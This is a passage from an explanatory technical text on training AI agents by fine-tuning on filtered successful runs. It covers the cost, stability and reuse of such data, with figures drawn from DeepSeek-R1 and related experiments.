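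Other developers use failed runs to create training data. For *Motif 3* (2026), a preliminary model identified decisions in failed runs that were likely to cause problems. The developers generated similar situations with corrected actions, added them to the training data, and trained the final model from the pretrained checkpoint.

A form of rationalisation is also still used. In MintAct's phone data, the teacher's written reasoning lacked detail, so Gao and colleagues gave another model the run so far and the correct next action, and asked it to write the reasoning. They found these more detailed traces vital. As in STaR, though, a trace may only justify the given action, and later reinforcement learning doesn't check for this.

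### Cost, stability and reuse

DeepSeek spent about 5,000 GPU hours creating its supervised datasets, out of 147,000 for R1-Zero and R1 together. At the rental price it assumed, that is $10,000 out of $294,000, so collecting the good attempts added little to the total cost. This doesn't mean filtering could have replaced reinforcement learning, because earlier reinforcement learning had produced the model that wrote those attempts.

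Filtering also suits tasks that take a long time to check. Reinforcement learning needs new results throughout training, and slow tests can leave expensive hardware idle. *DeepSeek-R1* gives this as the reason DeepSeek hadn't applied reinforcement learning to software engineering on a large scale, and proposes rejection sampling as one solution. With a filter, the tests can run on separate machines before training begins.

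Fine-tuning on a fixed dataset is also usually stable. In the EHR-Complex experiments, the loss of a 14-billion-parameter model fell smoothly from 0.311 to 0.089 in a single pass of 110 steps. If this is the average loss per token in natural logarithms, the typical probability of a training token rose from 73% to 91%. The model therefore learned to imitate the runs, but finding out whether it became a better agent requires a test on new questions.

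Developers can store the successful attempts and train other models on them without repeating the search. DeepSeek fine-tuned six smaller Qwen and Llama models, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, on the same 800,000 examples. One of the resulting models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, was the starting model for several of the experiments in earlier sections.

As the student improves, stored attempts no longer reflect what it would produce. Training only on fresh successes nearly matched GRPO in Xiong and colleagues' tests, but collecting fresh attempts gives up some of the computation saved by reusing stored ones. Once those attempts are collected, reinforcement learning can also use the failures among them with almost no extra computation.
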